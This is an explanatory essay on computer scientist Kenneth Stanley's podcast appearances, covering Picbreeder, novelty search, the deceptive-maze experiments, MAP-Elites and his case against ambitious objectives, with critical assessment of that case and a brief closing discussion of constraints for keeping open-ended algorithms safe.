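# Kenneth Stanley on Machine Learning Street Talk, 2021 to 2025

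## The guest, the podcast and the experiments they kept returning to

Kenneth Stanley is a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate designs with small random changes, keep some of the copies and repeat. Between January 2021 and July 2025 he appeared several times on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, where he argued that ambitious objectives mislead the people and algorithms that pursue them. An objective here is a stated goal with a measure of progress that a person or algorithm tries to improve. The early conversations are mostly about how to search for discoveries, but by 2025 the subject was how a neural network represents what it has learned.

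As a graduate student at the University of Texas at Austin, Stanley developed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that evolves neural networks, starting with small ones and adding neurons and connections over generations. He joined the University of Central Florida (UCF) in 2006 and founded a research group on evolutionary complexity, according to UCF's *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015). He also co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought and turned into Uber AI Labs, and later led the open-endedness team at OpenAI. He then launched Maven, a social network on which people follow interests instead of other people. He is now senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI to do science, according to its staff biography *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*.

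Open-endedness, the word in both job titles, is a process's ability to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. Stanley's usual example is natural evolution, which produced photosynthesis, eyesight and human intelligence in a single run. He wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) with Joel Lehman, his former doctoral student at UCF. The book extends the argument from algorithms to science and society.

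### The podcast and the appearances

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, and Keith Duggar appears on it regularly. Interviews often last more than an hour, and sometimes more than four. The show's opening episode, which came out before Stanley's first visit, was about a paper he co-wrote on an enhanced version of POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer). POET evolves two-legged virtual robots and the obstacle courses they walk on at the same time, and sometimes moves a robot from one course to another. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes a robot that had learned to cross flat ground while dragging a knee. On a course with short stumps it had to learn to walk upright, and when it returned to the flat course it finished much faster than before.

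The hosts admired Stanley. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) credit his book and their first interview with him for years of later interviews and discussions, so the hosts' agreement with him is weak evidence that a claim is right.

Stanley first appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk in *#038* (2021). He returned in 2022 for *#72 Prof. KEN STANLEY 2.0* and *#81 JULIAN TOGELIUS, Prof. KEN STANLEY*, and later to present Maven in *Kenneth Stanley created a new social network based on serendipity and divergence*. In July 2025 the podcast released a short preview, *The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis (Intro)*, a day before the full conversation.

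| Released | Length | With Stanley | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2021 | 2 h 46 min | The show's hosts | The book, objectives, open-endedness |
| 29 March 2022 | 1 h 25 min | Tim Scarfe | Art, subjectivity, whether AI is a science |
| 20 November 2022 | 1 h 10 min | Julian Togelius, New York University | Games, general intelligence, creativity |
| 28 February 2024 | – | Tim Scarfe | Maven |
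| 5 July 2025 | 15 min | Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar, Akarsh Kumar of MIT | Preview of the next day's episode |
| 6 July 2025 | 2 h 16 min | Akarsh Kumar | How neural networks represent what they learn |

Stanley and Togelius recorded their episode in March 2022, eight months before its release, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's video notes. It therefore belongs with the conversation about art and doesn't show what Stanley thought that November. The interview in the 2021 episode lasts only about an hour and a half, since the chapter list has the main show starting an hour and a quarter in, after a long introduction.

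The July 2025 videos have circulated under several titles, including "Spaghetti" and "Impostor", but these are the same recordings, not additional appearances. Machine Learning Street Talk's episode list up to 2 November 2026 includes no later appearance by Stanley, although Kumar returned on 10 October 2026.

### Picbreeder and the car

Picbreeder and a maze experiment, both from Stanley's Florida years, recur in these conversations. The chapter list of the 2021 episode has three entries on Picbreeder and one on the maze, and the notes to both 2022 episodes link to the paper that contains the maze experiment.

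Picbreeder was a website, started in 2007, where visitors bred pictures. Jimmy Secretan, a graduate student at UCF, had the idea and built the site with four fellow students under Stanley's supervision. Stanley had asked the National Science Foundation to fund it, but Quanta Magazine reports that the foundation turned him down because the project's objective was unclear.

A visitor saw 15 similar images, picked one or more that looked interesting and pressed a button marked "Evolve". The site then made 15 new variants of the choice, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could repeat this as many times as they liked and then publish the result, which anyone else could open and continue breeding from. Stanley calls this last step branching. Thirty people contributed to the ancestry of one image.

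A small neural network generated each picture. For every point in the image, it took the horizontal and vertical position and the distance from the centre as inputs, and produced a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Its internal nodes computed simple functions, such as a sine wave, which gives repetition, or a bell curve, which gives symmetry. Breeding changed the network: mutations altered the strength of some connections, and NEAT occasionally added a node. Because the same network produced every point, one small change could reshape the whole picture.

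Most such networks produce nothing worth looking at. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides for a talk, Stanley calls the space of possible images "desolate" and shows many samples of random blobs. Yet in seven years a little over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images, including a skull, a butterfly, a teapot and a penguin. The skull's network came up again in 2025.

Stanley's own find was a car. He had opened an alien face bred by another user, hoping to breed more alien faces. Over some generations, the round eyes happened to move down the picture until they looked like wheels, so he dropped the aliens and bred a sports car. If he had set out to breed a car, he would never have picked the alien, because it looks nothing like a car. He would not have bred the alien himself either; another user had to do that first, for their own reasons. Stanley told UCF, "None of this theory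 would exist if I hadn't bred that car."

The alien face is what Stanley calls a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one possible, often without resembling it. He traced the ancestry of the site's other striking images and found the same pattern in nearly all of them.

Family trees picked out after the fact are suggestive at best, and the group also ran a more direct test. It used images that users had already bred as targets. For each target, a program started from random blobs and chose as parents the pictures that looked most like the target. Stanley says the results were terrible after 30,000 generations. He argues that a better image-matching program would do even worse, because the skull's ancestors do not look like a skull. The test shows that resemblance to the finished picture is a bad measure of progress. It does not establish Stanley's broader conclusion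 that one can find such things only by not looking for them. Someone who wanted a car and could see that low round eyes might pass for wheels would be using a different measure, which the runs did not test.

The target-matching program suffers from deception, which means that steps that raise the measured score lead away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube worn on the fingers. Pulling them apart looks like progress but only tightens the tube, and the wearer gets free by pushing them together, which looks like a step back. For its experiments, the paper uses a looser definition, in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time. That definition counts nearly any failure as deception, so the narrower one is more informative. Some researchers in the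 field think the importance of deception is exaggerated, while one concluded that every challenging problem contains some.

### Novelty search

On Picbreeder people did the selecting, by an eye for what was interesting. Stanley holds that no score can capture this judgment, which he calls interestingness. To build an algorithm without an objective, he and Lehman needed a stand-in that a computer could calculate, and they chose novelty, on the reasoning that anything that behaves differently from what came before might turn out to be a stepping stone. The resulting algorithm, novelty search, works like this:

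1. Run every candidate and record what it did as a point in a space of behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the point can simply be the place where it stopped.
2. Measure how far that point lies from its nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their day.
3. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores, and add any candidate above a set threshold to the archive.
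4. Repeat. Check each candidate against the goal only in order to know when to stop.

The score in the second step is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, where the experimenter chooses k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is a measure of difference suited to the task. For the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley used the squared straight-line distance between stopping places.

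Suppose k is 2, the goal lies at (2, 4) behind a wall, and three earlier robots stopped at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Robot A now stops at (2, 2) and robot B at (6, 1). A's two nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1, so A scores 1. B's nearest neighbours are the robot at (2, 1) and A, at squared distances of 16 and 17, so B scores the average, 16.5. Novelty search therefore breeds from B, whereas a search that rewards closeness to the goal would breed from A, which is 2 units from the goal while B is 5 units away. The reward for reaching B's corner then starts to fall. A later robot that stops at (6, 2), beside B, has neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 16 and scores only 8.5.

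Novelty search differs from trying everything because thousands of different networks will leave a robot in the same spot, and the algorithm counts them as one behaviour. NEAT also starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to come first, and once those are used up a candidate has to do something more complicated to count as new. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found.

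The experimenter still has to decide which differences count as behaviour. Recording where a robot stops already favours location, which is what matters in a maze. The algorithm isn't given the position of the exit, but its designers have set it up to explore places.

### The maze

The 2011 experiment compared two ways of rewarding the same evolving robots. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal, and a neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. Goal-directed search rewarded a robot for stopping close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded it for stopping somewhere new. Everything else, including NEAT's settings, was identical. As a check, Lehman and Stanley added a version with random rewards.

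They drew two mazes, both with dead ends that run close to the goal. In the hard one, a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots. The third row of the table shows a later variation in which they removed two of the hard maze's outer walls.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by goal-directed search | Solved with random rewards |
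| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. Novelty search also found smaller networks, with about 25 connections compared with 67 for goal-directed search. This was an early sign that how a search proceeds can affect the kind of network it finds, which became the main topic of the conversations in 2025.

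Novelty search became known for its result on the hard maze. Goal-directed search did no better there than random rewards, so closeness to the goal carried no useful information. Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to be deceptive. Their result proves that an objective can be worse than useless and that ignoring it can work, but 40 runs on one map cannot show how often real problems are built like this maze. As a step toward answering that, they tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot, a standard and much harder control problem. It evolved controllers that walked significantly further than those from goal-directed search.

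The method was also more robust than one might expect. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times along its route, which gave the algorithm a vastly larger space of behaviours to explore, it solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. When they let it distinguish only 16 regions of the maze, it still solved it but took about three times as long.

Opening the maze's outer walls hurt novelty search far more. A robot could now wander off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes, and novelty search fell from 39 successes in 40 runs to 5 in 100. Goal-directed search did no better, with 2 successes. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on the walls, because in a closed maze a robot soon runs out of new places to stop unless it learns to get around obstacles.

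## 2021: the case against ambitious objectives

The main subject of Stanley's first appearance on Machine Learning Street Talk, in January 2021, was his book with Lehman, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The show's chapter list for the episode gives the hosts' questions but not his answers. He answered many of the same questions on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 130*, 2021) and SuperDataScience (*SDS 611*, 2022).

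### The argument

The book's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A goal is ambitious when nobody knows the steps that lead to it.
2. Most of those steps do not resemble the goal.
3. A measure of progress scores each step by how close it seems to the goal. It therefore marks down many of the steps that matter and rewards some that lead to a dead end.
4. People who follow the measure get stuck. They also miss the discoveries they would have made by following their own interests.
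5. People who pursue what interests them accumulate stepping stones without knowing what these are for, and some of the stones lead to great things.

Stanley concludes that a society will achieve more by collecting interesting things than by aiming at ambitious goals.

His favourite illustration is the computer. *Review Essay*, a 2026 essay on the book, explains that engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, later needed more than 18,000 of them. Someone in 1900 who wanted to build a computer would have had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley imagined gathering the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and ordering them to build a computer. They would fail because they had no electricity and didn't know they needed it. They would also stop working on whatever they might otherwise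 have discovered.

Jim Rutt, the host, replied that vacuum tubes were only one route to the computer, since people have also built computing machines from gears and electrical relays. Stanley agreed, but he expected almost every route to be counterintuitive. Rutt also observed that by about 1940 the computer was only two or three steps away, and people then built one on purpose to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

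YouTube, which began as a dating site, is a weaker example because a site for dating videos already looks a lot like a site for videos in general. Its history shows the value of changing a plan when something better turns up, which is easier to accept than the claim that ambitious plans are self-defeating.

Stanley accepts modest objectives. Someone who wants lunch should go to the refrigerator, and a company can sensibly aim to release the next version of its software. On The Jim Rutt Show he limited these to goals about one stepping stone away, and gave curing cancer and creating AI as examples of goals beyond that. Rutt, a former entrepreneur, thought people could see a few steps further. He advises founders to combine existing technologies with exactly one new thing.

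The Machine Learning Street Talk hosts asked why every ambitious objective should involve deception. Stanley told Rutt that a problem without deception would not be hard. His answer nearly makes the second premise true by definition, and problems can be hard for other reasons. A long bridge takes steel, money and years of work, but each finished span brings the builders closer to the far bank. If "ambitious" covers only goals with unknown and misleading steps, the argument is much easier to defend but applies to fewer goals, and Stanley has not shown how many.

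### Benchmarks, committees and schools

Machine Learning Street Talk's notes say that Stanley sees danger in his own field's obsession with yearly improvement on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. He told Rutt that to get a paper into a top AI conference, researchers usually have to beat the best existing score, if only by 0.1%. Reviewers reject papers that have interesting ideas but no better score, so other researchers never get to build on those ideas.

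He found this ironic because AI researchers are experts on search. They know that an algorithm that only takes the next small improvement ends up at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything nearby but may be far from the best. He made the same complaint about theorems, because a proof that an algorithm has some desirable property doesn't show that the algorithm will lead to further progress.

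Stanley expected a field run this way to keep getting trapped. Language models have since improved enormously while their developers competed on benchmarks, which fits that prediction poorly. Some of the history still arguably supports him. The transformer, the network design behind these models, came out of work on machine translation, which few people would have picked as the route to a general-purpose assistant. But its inventors were trying to beat the best translation scores, so work towards one objective can evidently produce stepping stones for another.

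As a remedy, Stanley and Lehman imagined a journal whose reviewers could discuss a paper's idea but not its results. Papers would still report results, so readers could check them. Stanley argues that scores let reviewers avoid thinking about the idea. He told Rutt that anyone can see that a number has gone up, but sensing what is worth pursuing takes years of training. The journal would make more use of that expertise, though it would also remove a check on reviewers who favour their own tastes.

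The 2021 episode also covered how society should pay for "treasure hunting", the dangers of voting, and committees, which the chapter list calls "the antithesis of innovation". *Review Essay* quotes a passage in which Stanley and Lehman argue that people disagree about which stepping stones are the most interesting, so a group that seeks consensus will not follow them.

Stanley gave Rutt a more detailed proposal for schools. In place of standardised tests, each teacher would regularly submit a portfolio to a small group of peers, perhaps fewer than a dozen. The reviewers would step in only if a teacher was clearly failing, and would otherwise share whatever looked promising. The highest-rated ideas might go to a central collection. The ratings are still a kind of vote, but unlike in a committee, many small groups judge separately, and teachers don't need anyone's agreement before trying something.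 Stanley said the book had had little influence on education.

### The hosts' objections

The hosts asked whether it is an oxymoron to drop objectives to achieve them. Stanley answered on SuperDataScience that following what is interesting raises the chance of achieving something great, but cannot make any particular achievement likely. He told Rutt that someone who wants to get into graduate school should not just wander around and hope.

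This removes the contradiction, but it is a weaker claim than he has made elsewhere. The abstract of a 2015 talk, in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Kenneth Stanley*, says that often, "to achieve our highest aspirations, we must be willing to abandon them." The maze experiment supports that stronger claim, since novelty search reached one particular exit. But the maze was small and closed, and *Review Essay* points out that the chance of finding a particular thing falls as the search space grows. The weaker claim is much less useful to a government that wants a cure for one disease.

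Another question was whether Stanley's argument is just about dividing resources between exploration and exploitation. In machine learning, exploitation means continuing in a direction that has paid off, and exploration means leaving it to look for something better. Stanley dislikes the comparison because researchers often equate exploration with random steps. Budd and Scarfe quote him as saying on their show, "The smart part is the exploration." He said on SuperDataScience that a person's sense of what is interesting draws on a lifetime of experience.

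He is right that curiosity is not random, but machine learning also has better forms of exploration than random ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including automatic curricula that choose tasks from which a system can still learn. The question of how to allocate resources also remains. Stanley told Rutt that following novelty is a gamble for people who can absorb a loss, and Rutt added that it suits cases where experiments need few resources and can run in parallel.

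Rutt also brought up the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no search algorithm is best for every possible problem. Stanley accepts that this applies to novelty search. Anyone arguing for novelty search therefore has to say which kinds of problem it suits.

The hosts also wondered whether objectives differ only in degree. Stanley largely concedes this by making an exception for modest goals, because goals can be one, three or thirty steps away. The exception is also hard to apply in advance, since nobody can count the steps along an unknown route.

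An anonymous commenter on Hacker News bluntly makes a related complaint, that Stanley blames goals for problems caused by bad measures. The maze supports the complaint, because straight-line distance to the exit is a bad guide for a robot, but walking distance would lead it right there.

A searcher can also keep the goal and use a better method. Rutt mentioned Trémaux's algorithm, which ignores distance, marks where it has been and turns back on reaching a junction it has already visited. A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a review on the forum LessWrong, suggests A*. This algorithm adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left, and keeps a list of places from which it could continue, so that when one path becomes too long it can resume from another.

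Stanley replied to Rutt that the maze is only a metaphor for problems where we know nothing about the search space, which might have a million dimensions. That defence is fair for such problems, but scientists usually know something about the spaces they search. The maze example is a good reason to distrust a single crude measure and keep other routes open, but a much weaker reason to give up the goal.

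The hosts also asked whether people could take shortcuts if they already knew what the innovations were. Stanley's example of ancient computer builders suggests that knowing computers are possible would not help, because the builders would still not know that they needed electricity. If they knew every intermediate invention, each would become a modest objective and an ordinary plan could work. The objection therefore doesn't damage his argument, but it does show how much a plan's success depends on what people already know.

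### What counts as new?

The hosts also asked, "Isn't everything novel in some sense?" This is a serious question for an algorithm that rewards novelty, because two robots that crash into the same wall an inch apart have done different things. Stanley told Rutt that almost everything interesting is novel, but many novel things are dull.

He also thinks a constant demand for novelty forces a system to learn. A robot shut in a room can crash into the walls in only so many ways before it has to work out how to open the door. If the demand continued long enough, he said, the robot would end up on Mars. But this depends on the room having walls, as the maze without outer walls showed.

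Hughes and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, offered a more exact answer three years after the episode. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artefact after another, such as pictures, robots or scientific papers. After seeing the first t artefacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The size of the error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

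- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose a student has read a laboratory's first five papers. Novelty means that for any later paper she tries to predict, an even later one would surprise her more. Learnability means that also reading papers six to nine would make the tenth easier to predict.

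A television showing random static fails the test, even though every frame is different. The observer soon learns that all patterns are equally likely, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises may continue, but having seen the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the learnability condition isn't met.

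This deals with the hosts' objection, because being different is no longer enough, but it doesn't specify who the observer is or which differences matter to that observer. Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness through the choice of error measure. For example, a student reading a paper will probably ignore the font and study the method. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would never surprise an observer who already knew perfect play in Go, while an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it. Once researchers choose an observer and an error measure, they can test whether a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

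The definition doesn't guarantee worthwhile results, either. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Stanley's notion of interestingness includes a judgment of worth, which has to come from outside the definition.

One of their examples also counts against rejecting all objectives. They classify AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, as open-ended for human players, although its objective was simply to win. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and winning kept requiring something new. A system with an objective can therefore be open-ended if the challenge keeps changing.

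### Could search lead to AGI?

The last main topic of the 2021 episode was whether search could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The chapter list gives only the question. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros had already suggested that open-endedness might both help researchers discover intelligence and be a component of AI itself.

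Evolution shows that a search can produce intelligence without aiming at it. *Review Essay* recounts that our ancestors included something like a flatworm, whose symmetrical body was a useful step towards intelligence, though nothing about it suggested where it would lead. But evolution had billions of years and a planet to work with, so it is little help in judging whether searching without that aim is the quickest way for engineers. SuperDataScience's summary of the 2022 interview presents open-ended algorithms as a possible stepping stone to AGI, but Stanley said in the interview that existing ones could keep going only for days or weeks.

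### From mazes and pictures to society

Early in the interview, the hosts asked what scientific evidence supports Stanley's ideas in everyday life. The book cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of adults credited some part of their career choice to serendipity. The study shows that chance often affects careers, but not that people who follow chance do better than people who plan, because it doesn't compare the two groups.

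The historical examples have a similar weakness, survivorship bias. Vacuum tubes and penicillin are famous because they proved useful. A fair test would also count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing useful, and would compare the overall record of curiosity-driven work with that of planned projects, allowing for what each cost.

Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* criticises the book on similar grounds. The reviewer finds its historical claims largely unsupported and suspects that Stanley found one neat result in Picbreeder and generalised from it. The reviewer also points out that somebody still has to recognise which discoveries are valuable. Stanley would agree, since he trusts experts to do that, but his experiments do not measure how well they do it.

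Planned successes are a harder problem for Stanley's argument. The Moon landings achieved an extremely ambitious goal. He described his doomed computer project as a kind of Manhattan Project, yet the real one built an atomic bomb within a few years. *Review Essay* defends the book on the Moon landings by arguing that NASA could break much of its task into engineering problems, which was impossible in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon.

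This distinction is reasonable, but it is too easy to make afterwards. If every plan that succeeds is then said to have had a modest objective, no success can count against the theory. Stanley would have to say beforehand which goals are too far away. He did this for cancer and AI on The Jim Rutt Show, so at least those claims can be tested.

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident but could not purify it into a usable drug, and a team under Howard Florey did much of that work. Similarly, the parts of the computer accumulated over a long period without a plan before people deliberately set out to build the machine. Both cases support funding research driven by curiosity, but in both, finishing the work also took people with a definite goal.

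The maze and Picbreeder experiments give research funders good reason to distrust crude measures of progress, but they cannot show how much of a budget should go to curiosity-driven research. The most useful evidence for funders would come from comparing experts who follow their curiosity with equally good experts who pursue an ambitious goal, which these experiments did not do.

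## 2022 to 2024: subjectivity, AGI and a social network without likes

The journal Stanley and Lehman imagined would depend on its reviewers' personal judgment, and judgment was the main subject when Stanley returned to the podcast in March 2022. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, he began by saying it is worth questioning whether AI is a science. He thought future progress depended on researchers embracing more subjectivity. The notes give only titles for most of the discussion, but he explained much of his thinking in other interviews.

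### Art, science and judgment

One chapter of the episode covers the close connection between AI and art. On SuperDataScience that September, Stanley described an early talk at the Rhode Island School of Design. He had been presenting his findings on objectives as a technical matter, but the art students and artists there took them personally. Their parents kept asking what their work was for, and he was telling them that some worthwhile work has no objective anyone can state. Their relief helped persuade him to write a book for the general public.

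His doubts about AI as a science fit the way Picbreeder began. Stanley told Jim O'Shaughnessy, in *The Trap of the Objective* (2025), that his group had no hypothesis to test when it built the site, although textbook science starts with one. He was sure only that something interesting would happen if enough people bred pictures. The site recorded every choice, so the group could later work out what had happened, which biologists can rarely do with fossils.

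Plenty of ordinary science starts this way, as when astronomers survey the sky to see what is there. Later tests turn such discoveries into knowledge, and Stanley's group ran some, including the maze experiment. His best work therefore used judgment to find a question and measurement to help answer it.

Stanley thinks most institutions leave too little room for people's sense of what is interesting. He said on SuperDataScience that people like objectives because they can measure progress towards them, and he called this love of assessment a "security blanket". This sense of the interesting differs from person to person and works best in a field the person knows. A lifelong gardener, for example, will notice things in a garden that other people miss. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that such a judgment may even draw on more information than an objective does, because people know their own past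 well but know very little about a distant goal.

Judgment without a shared measure is hard to check, though. If one reviewer finds an idea exciting and another finds it dull, they have no score to settle the matter, and the more powerful reviewer may simply win. Stanley conceded much of this on SuperDataScience. He said he could not prove with numbers that seeking novelty is more intelligent than maximising a score, and that someone else might mean something different by intelligence, but that "it doesn't mean we can't discuss it."

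That is a good reason to keep talking about such questions, but it doesn't help anyone find out who is right. Long experience can also mislead. In Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, Stanley himself observed that experienced researchers are often more entrenched in current thinking than PhD students.

A stronger reply is that anyone can check the track record of a subjective judgment. Picbreeder's records would allow a test of whether a sense of what is interesting predicts anything. Experienced users could pick the most promising images from a set without seeing their descendants, and researchers could then count how many later images descended from each image in the set. Somebody would still have to decide whether the descendants were any good.

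### Definitions, understanding and consciousness

The last chapter of the March episode is titled "Appeal to definitions, knowledge itself blocks discovery". Stanley's own key term, interestingness, has no formal definition. On SuperDataScience he suggested that formalising it would be about as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence, so anyone who insisted on a definition first would never get started.

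The history of science gives this view some support. People built useful thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. But definitions help once research has begun. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, for instance, made it possible to say exactly why television static is not open-ended.

The hosts and Stanley also discussed what it means to understand something. The notes don't give his answer, but six months later, on SuperDataScience, he drew a related distinction between expertise and intelligence. He said a language model might know more organic chemistry than most people because its training data supplied that expertise. By intelligence he meant the underlying ability to learn, which he found "very alien" in these models. He would rather have a machine with the mind of a two-year-old, because he expected any expertise built on top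 of it to be as solid as a person's. He did not yet have an experiment to support his impression of what was wrong inside the models.

Another chapter is titled "Slightly conscious". A month before the episode came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that existing technology might be "slightly conscious", as The New York Times reported. Other chapters cover free will, whether people have subjective experience, and David Chalmers, the philosopher who asks why physical processes in the brain come with experience. The notes don't include Stanley's position on any of these topics. His case for subjective judgment doesn't depend on them, because a researcher's hunch can be useful whether or not a machine could feel anything.

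### Julian Togelius and general intelligence

Julian Togelius, Stanley's fellow guest in the episode released that November, is a computer scientist at New York University. He uses evolutionary algorithms to generate levels, maps and rules for games, according to Fowler (2024) in *Ep. 167*. The published notes list the topics and some background reading, which together show what was at issue, but they do not record where he and Stanley agreed or differed.

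In a paper included in the reading on general intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Budd and Scarfe contrast this with the view of François Chollet, an AI researcher who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills and rejects a single scale for every kind of mind. Under both definitions, someone else supplies the goals or tasks. Chollet treats open-endedness as something beyond intelligence, whereas Stanley thinks an intelligent being has to keep finding interesting things to pursue for their own sake.

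Stanley said on SuperDataScience that humans without open-endedness would be "just robots". He worried that machine learning was getting very good at things people had already done, which he considered very different from doing something new. That contrast was too sharp even then, since AlphaGo's Move 37, which Budd and Scarfe call an authentic creative discovery, dates from 2016. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. But people chose the game and many of the problems, so Stanley can still argue that the machines were not deciding what was worth doing.

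He was confident that AGI would have to be open-ended, but he called the idea that only an open-ended algorithm could produce it a "slightly weaker argument" that nobody could prove.

Stanley and Togelius also discussed the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself would do so faster and faster. Machine Learning Street Talk's reading list includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in the 1960s, and an essay in which Chollet argues that such an explosion is impossible. The list also includes the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help it reach its goal.

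Stanley's theory suggests a difficulty for such a program. It could accept a change that looks bad now only if it could prove that the change would help later, and he holds that nobody can foresee where the most important stepping stones lead. A system that tried many changes and kept a variety of them would avoid this difficulty, so the argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Overfitting and the value of a population

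Another topic was overfitting in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. A program overfits when it learns the details of its training instead of the general skill. For example, a program that practises on one game level may memorise when to jump and then fail on a level where the gap is a little wider. Budd and Scarfe's more advanced example is AlphaZero, which is stronger than any human at chess but would need retraining if one rule changed, while the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could adapt at once.

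One remedy is to keep changing the levels, using algorithms to generate new ones. The reading list includes a competition based on NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot succeed by memorising the map.

Another remedy is to keep many different solutions. The two guests discussed how to preserve diversity and what a population provides, and the reading list includes MAP-Elites, an algorithm for collecting good solutions of many kinds. Suppose an engineer wants fast walking robots and sorts them by height and weight, with ten bands for each. This makes a grid of 100 cells, and the algorithm fills it as follows:

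1. Test some random robots and put each in the cell for its height and weight. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its robot with small changes and test the copy.
3. Find the cell for the copy's own height and weight. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the robot already there.
4. Repeat from the second step.

A tall robot that walks at one metre per second can survive alongside a short one that walks at three, because they never compete. If a descendant of the tall robot is short and walks at four, it replaces the short robot. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded the tall ancestor. Quanta Magazine describes this indirect route, in which a varied population ends up walking better than one evolved directly for walking.

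On SuperDataScience, Stanley valued such algorithms for producing a repertoire in one run, so that an engineer who later needs a lighter robot may already have one. He thought the algorithms would also suit art and music, where people want to branch out into new styles, and he hoped to see them working alongside people as they explored.

MAP-Elites also weakens the case against objectives. It uses speed as an objective throughout, but only to compare robots of similar height and weight. Its success suggests that a score does less harm when it cannot eliminate unusual candidates.

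The method has limits that matter to Stanley. As with novelty search, somebody has to choose which differences count, and testing robots for 100 cells takes more work than looking for one winner. The grid is also fixed, so once every cell holds a good robot, the algorithm can only make small improvements. When Stanley read a draft of Budd and Scarfe's essay, he described the deepest kind of creativity as "adding new dimensions to the universe", which an algorithm cannot do by filling in a fixed grid.

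### Keeping open-ended algorithms safe

In September 2022, Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience, asked Stanley how to stop open-ended algorithms from doing something dangerous. Stanley agreed that an algorithm rewarded for novelty will do things its designers did not expect, and that this raises safety issues. But he didn't think people could avoid the problem by not using such algorithms, because once intelligent machines work among people, each side will build on the other's ideas, and the combination will be open-ended whether or not anyone intended it.

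He therefore wanted researchers to study open-ended algorithms now, in small enclosed experiments, as a model of the world that is coming. This is sensible as long as the experiments stay enclosed. Adding more open-ended systems to the outside world could still make it change faster or less predictably.

Stanley proposed constraints as a means of control. He acknowledged that it was paradoxical to control a process whose whole point is freedom from control, but pointed out that only a completely random process has no constraints, and it produces mostly garbage. Natural evolution has a very demanding constraint, since every organism must be a "walking Xerox machine" that can copy itself or its line ends. He imagined a god who instead gave a child to anything above a certain weight. Evolution would then produce large, inert blobs, because organisms would only have to be heavy enough.

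He also warned that tightening constraints for safety reduces creativity, and that too many constraints lead to stagnation. But the effect on creativity depends on which constraint one chooses. In his own example, the need to reproduce is a far stricter constraint than a minimum weight, yet it leads to more interesting creatures. Budd and Scarfe, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, argue more generally that constraints make creative thought possible.

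Deadly parasites meet evolution's requirement to reproduce, so a constraint that makes a process interesting does not necessarily make it safe. Stanley did not say which constraints would do both. He discussed the dangers of AI again in a 2025 debate.

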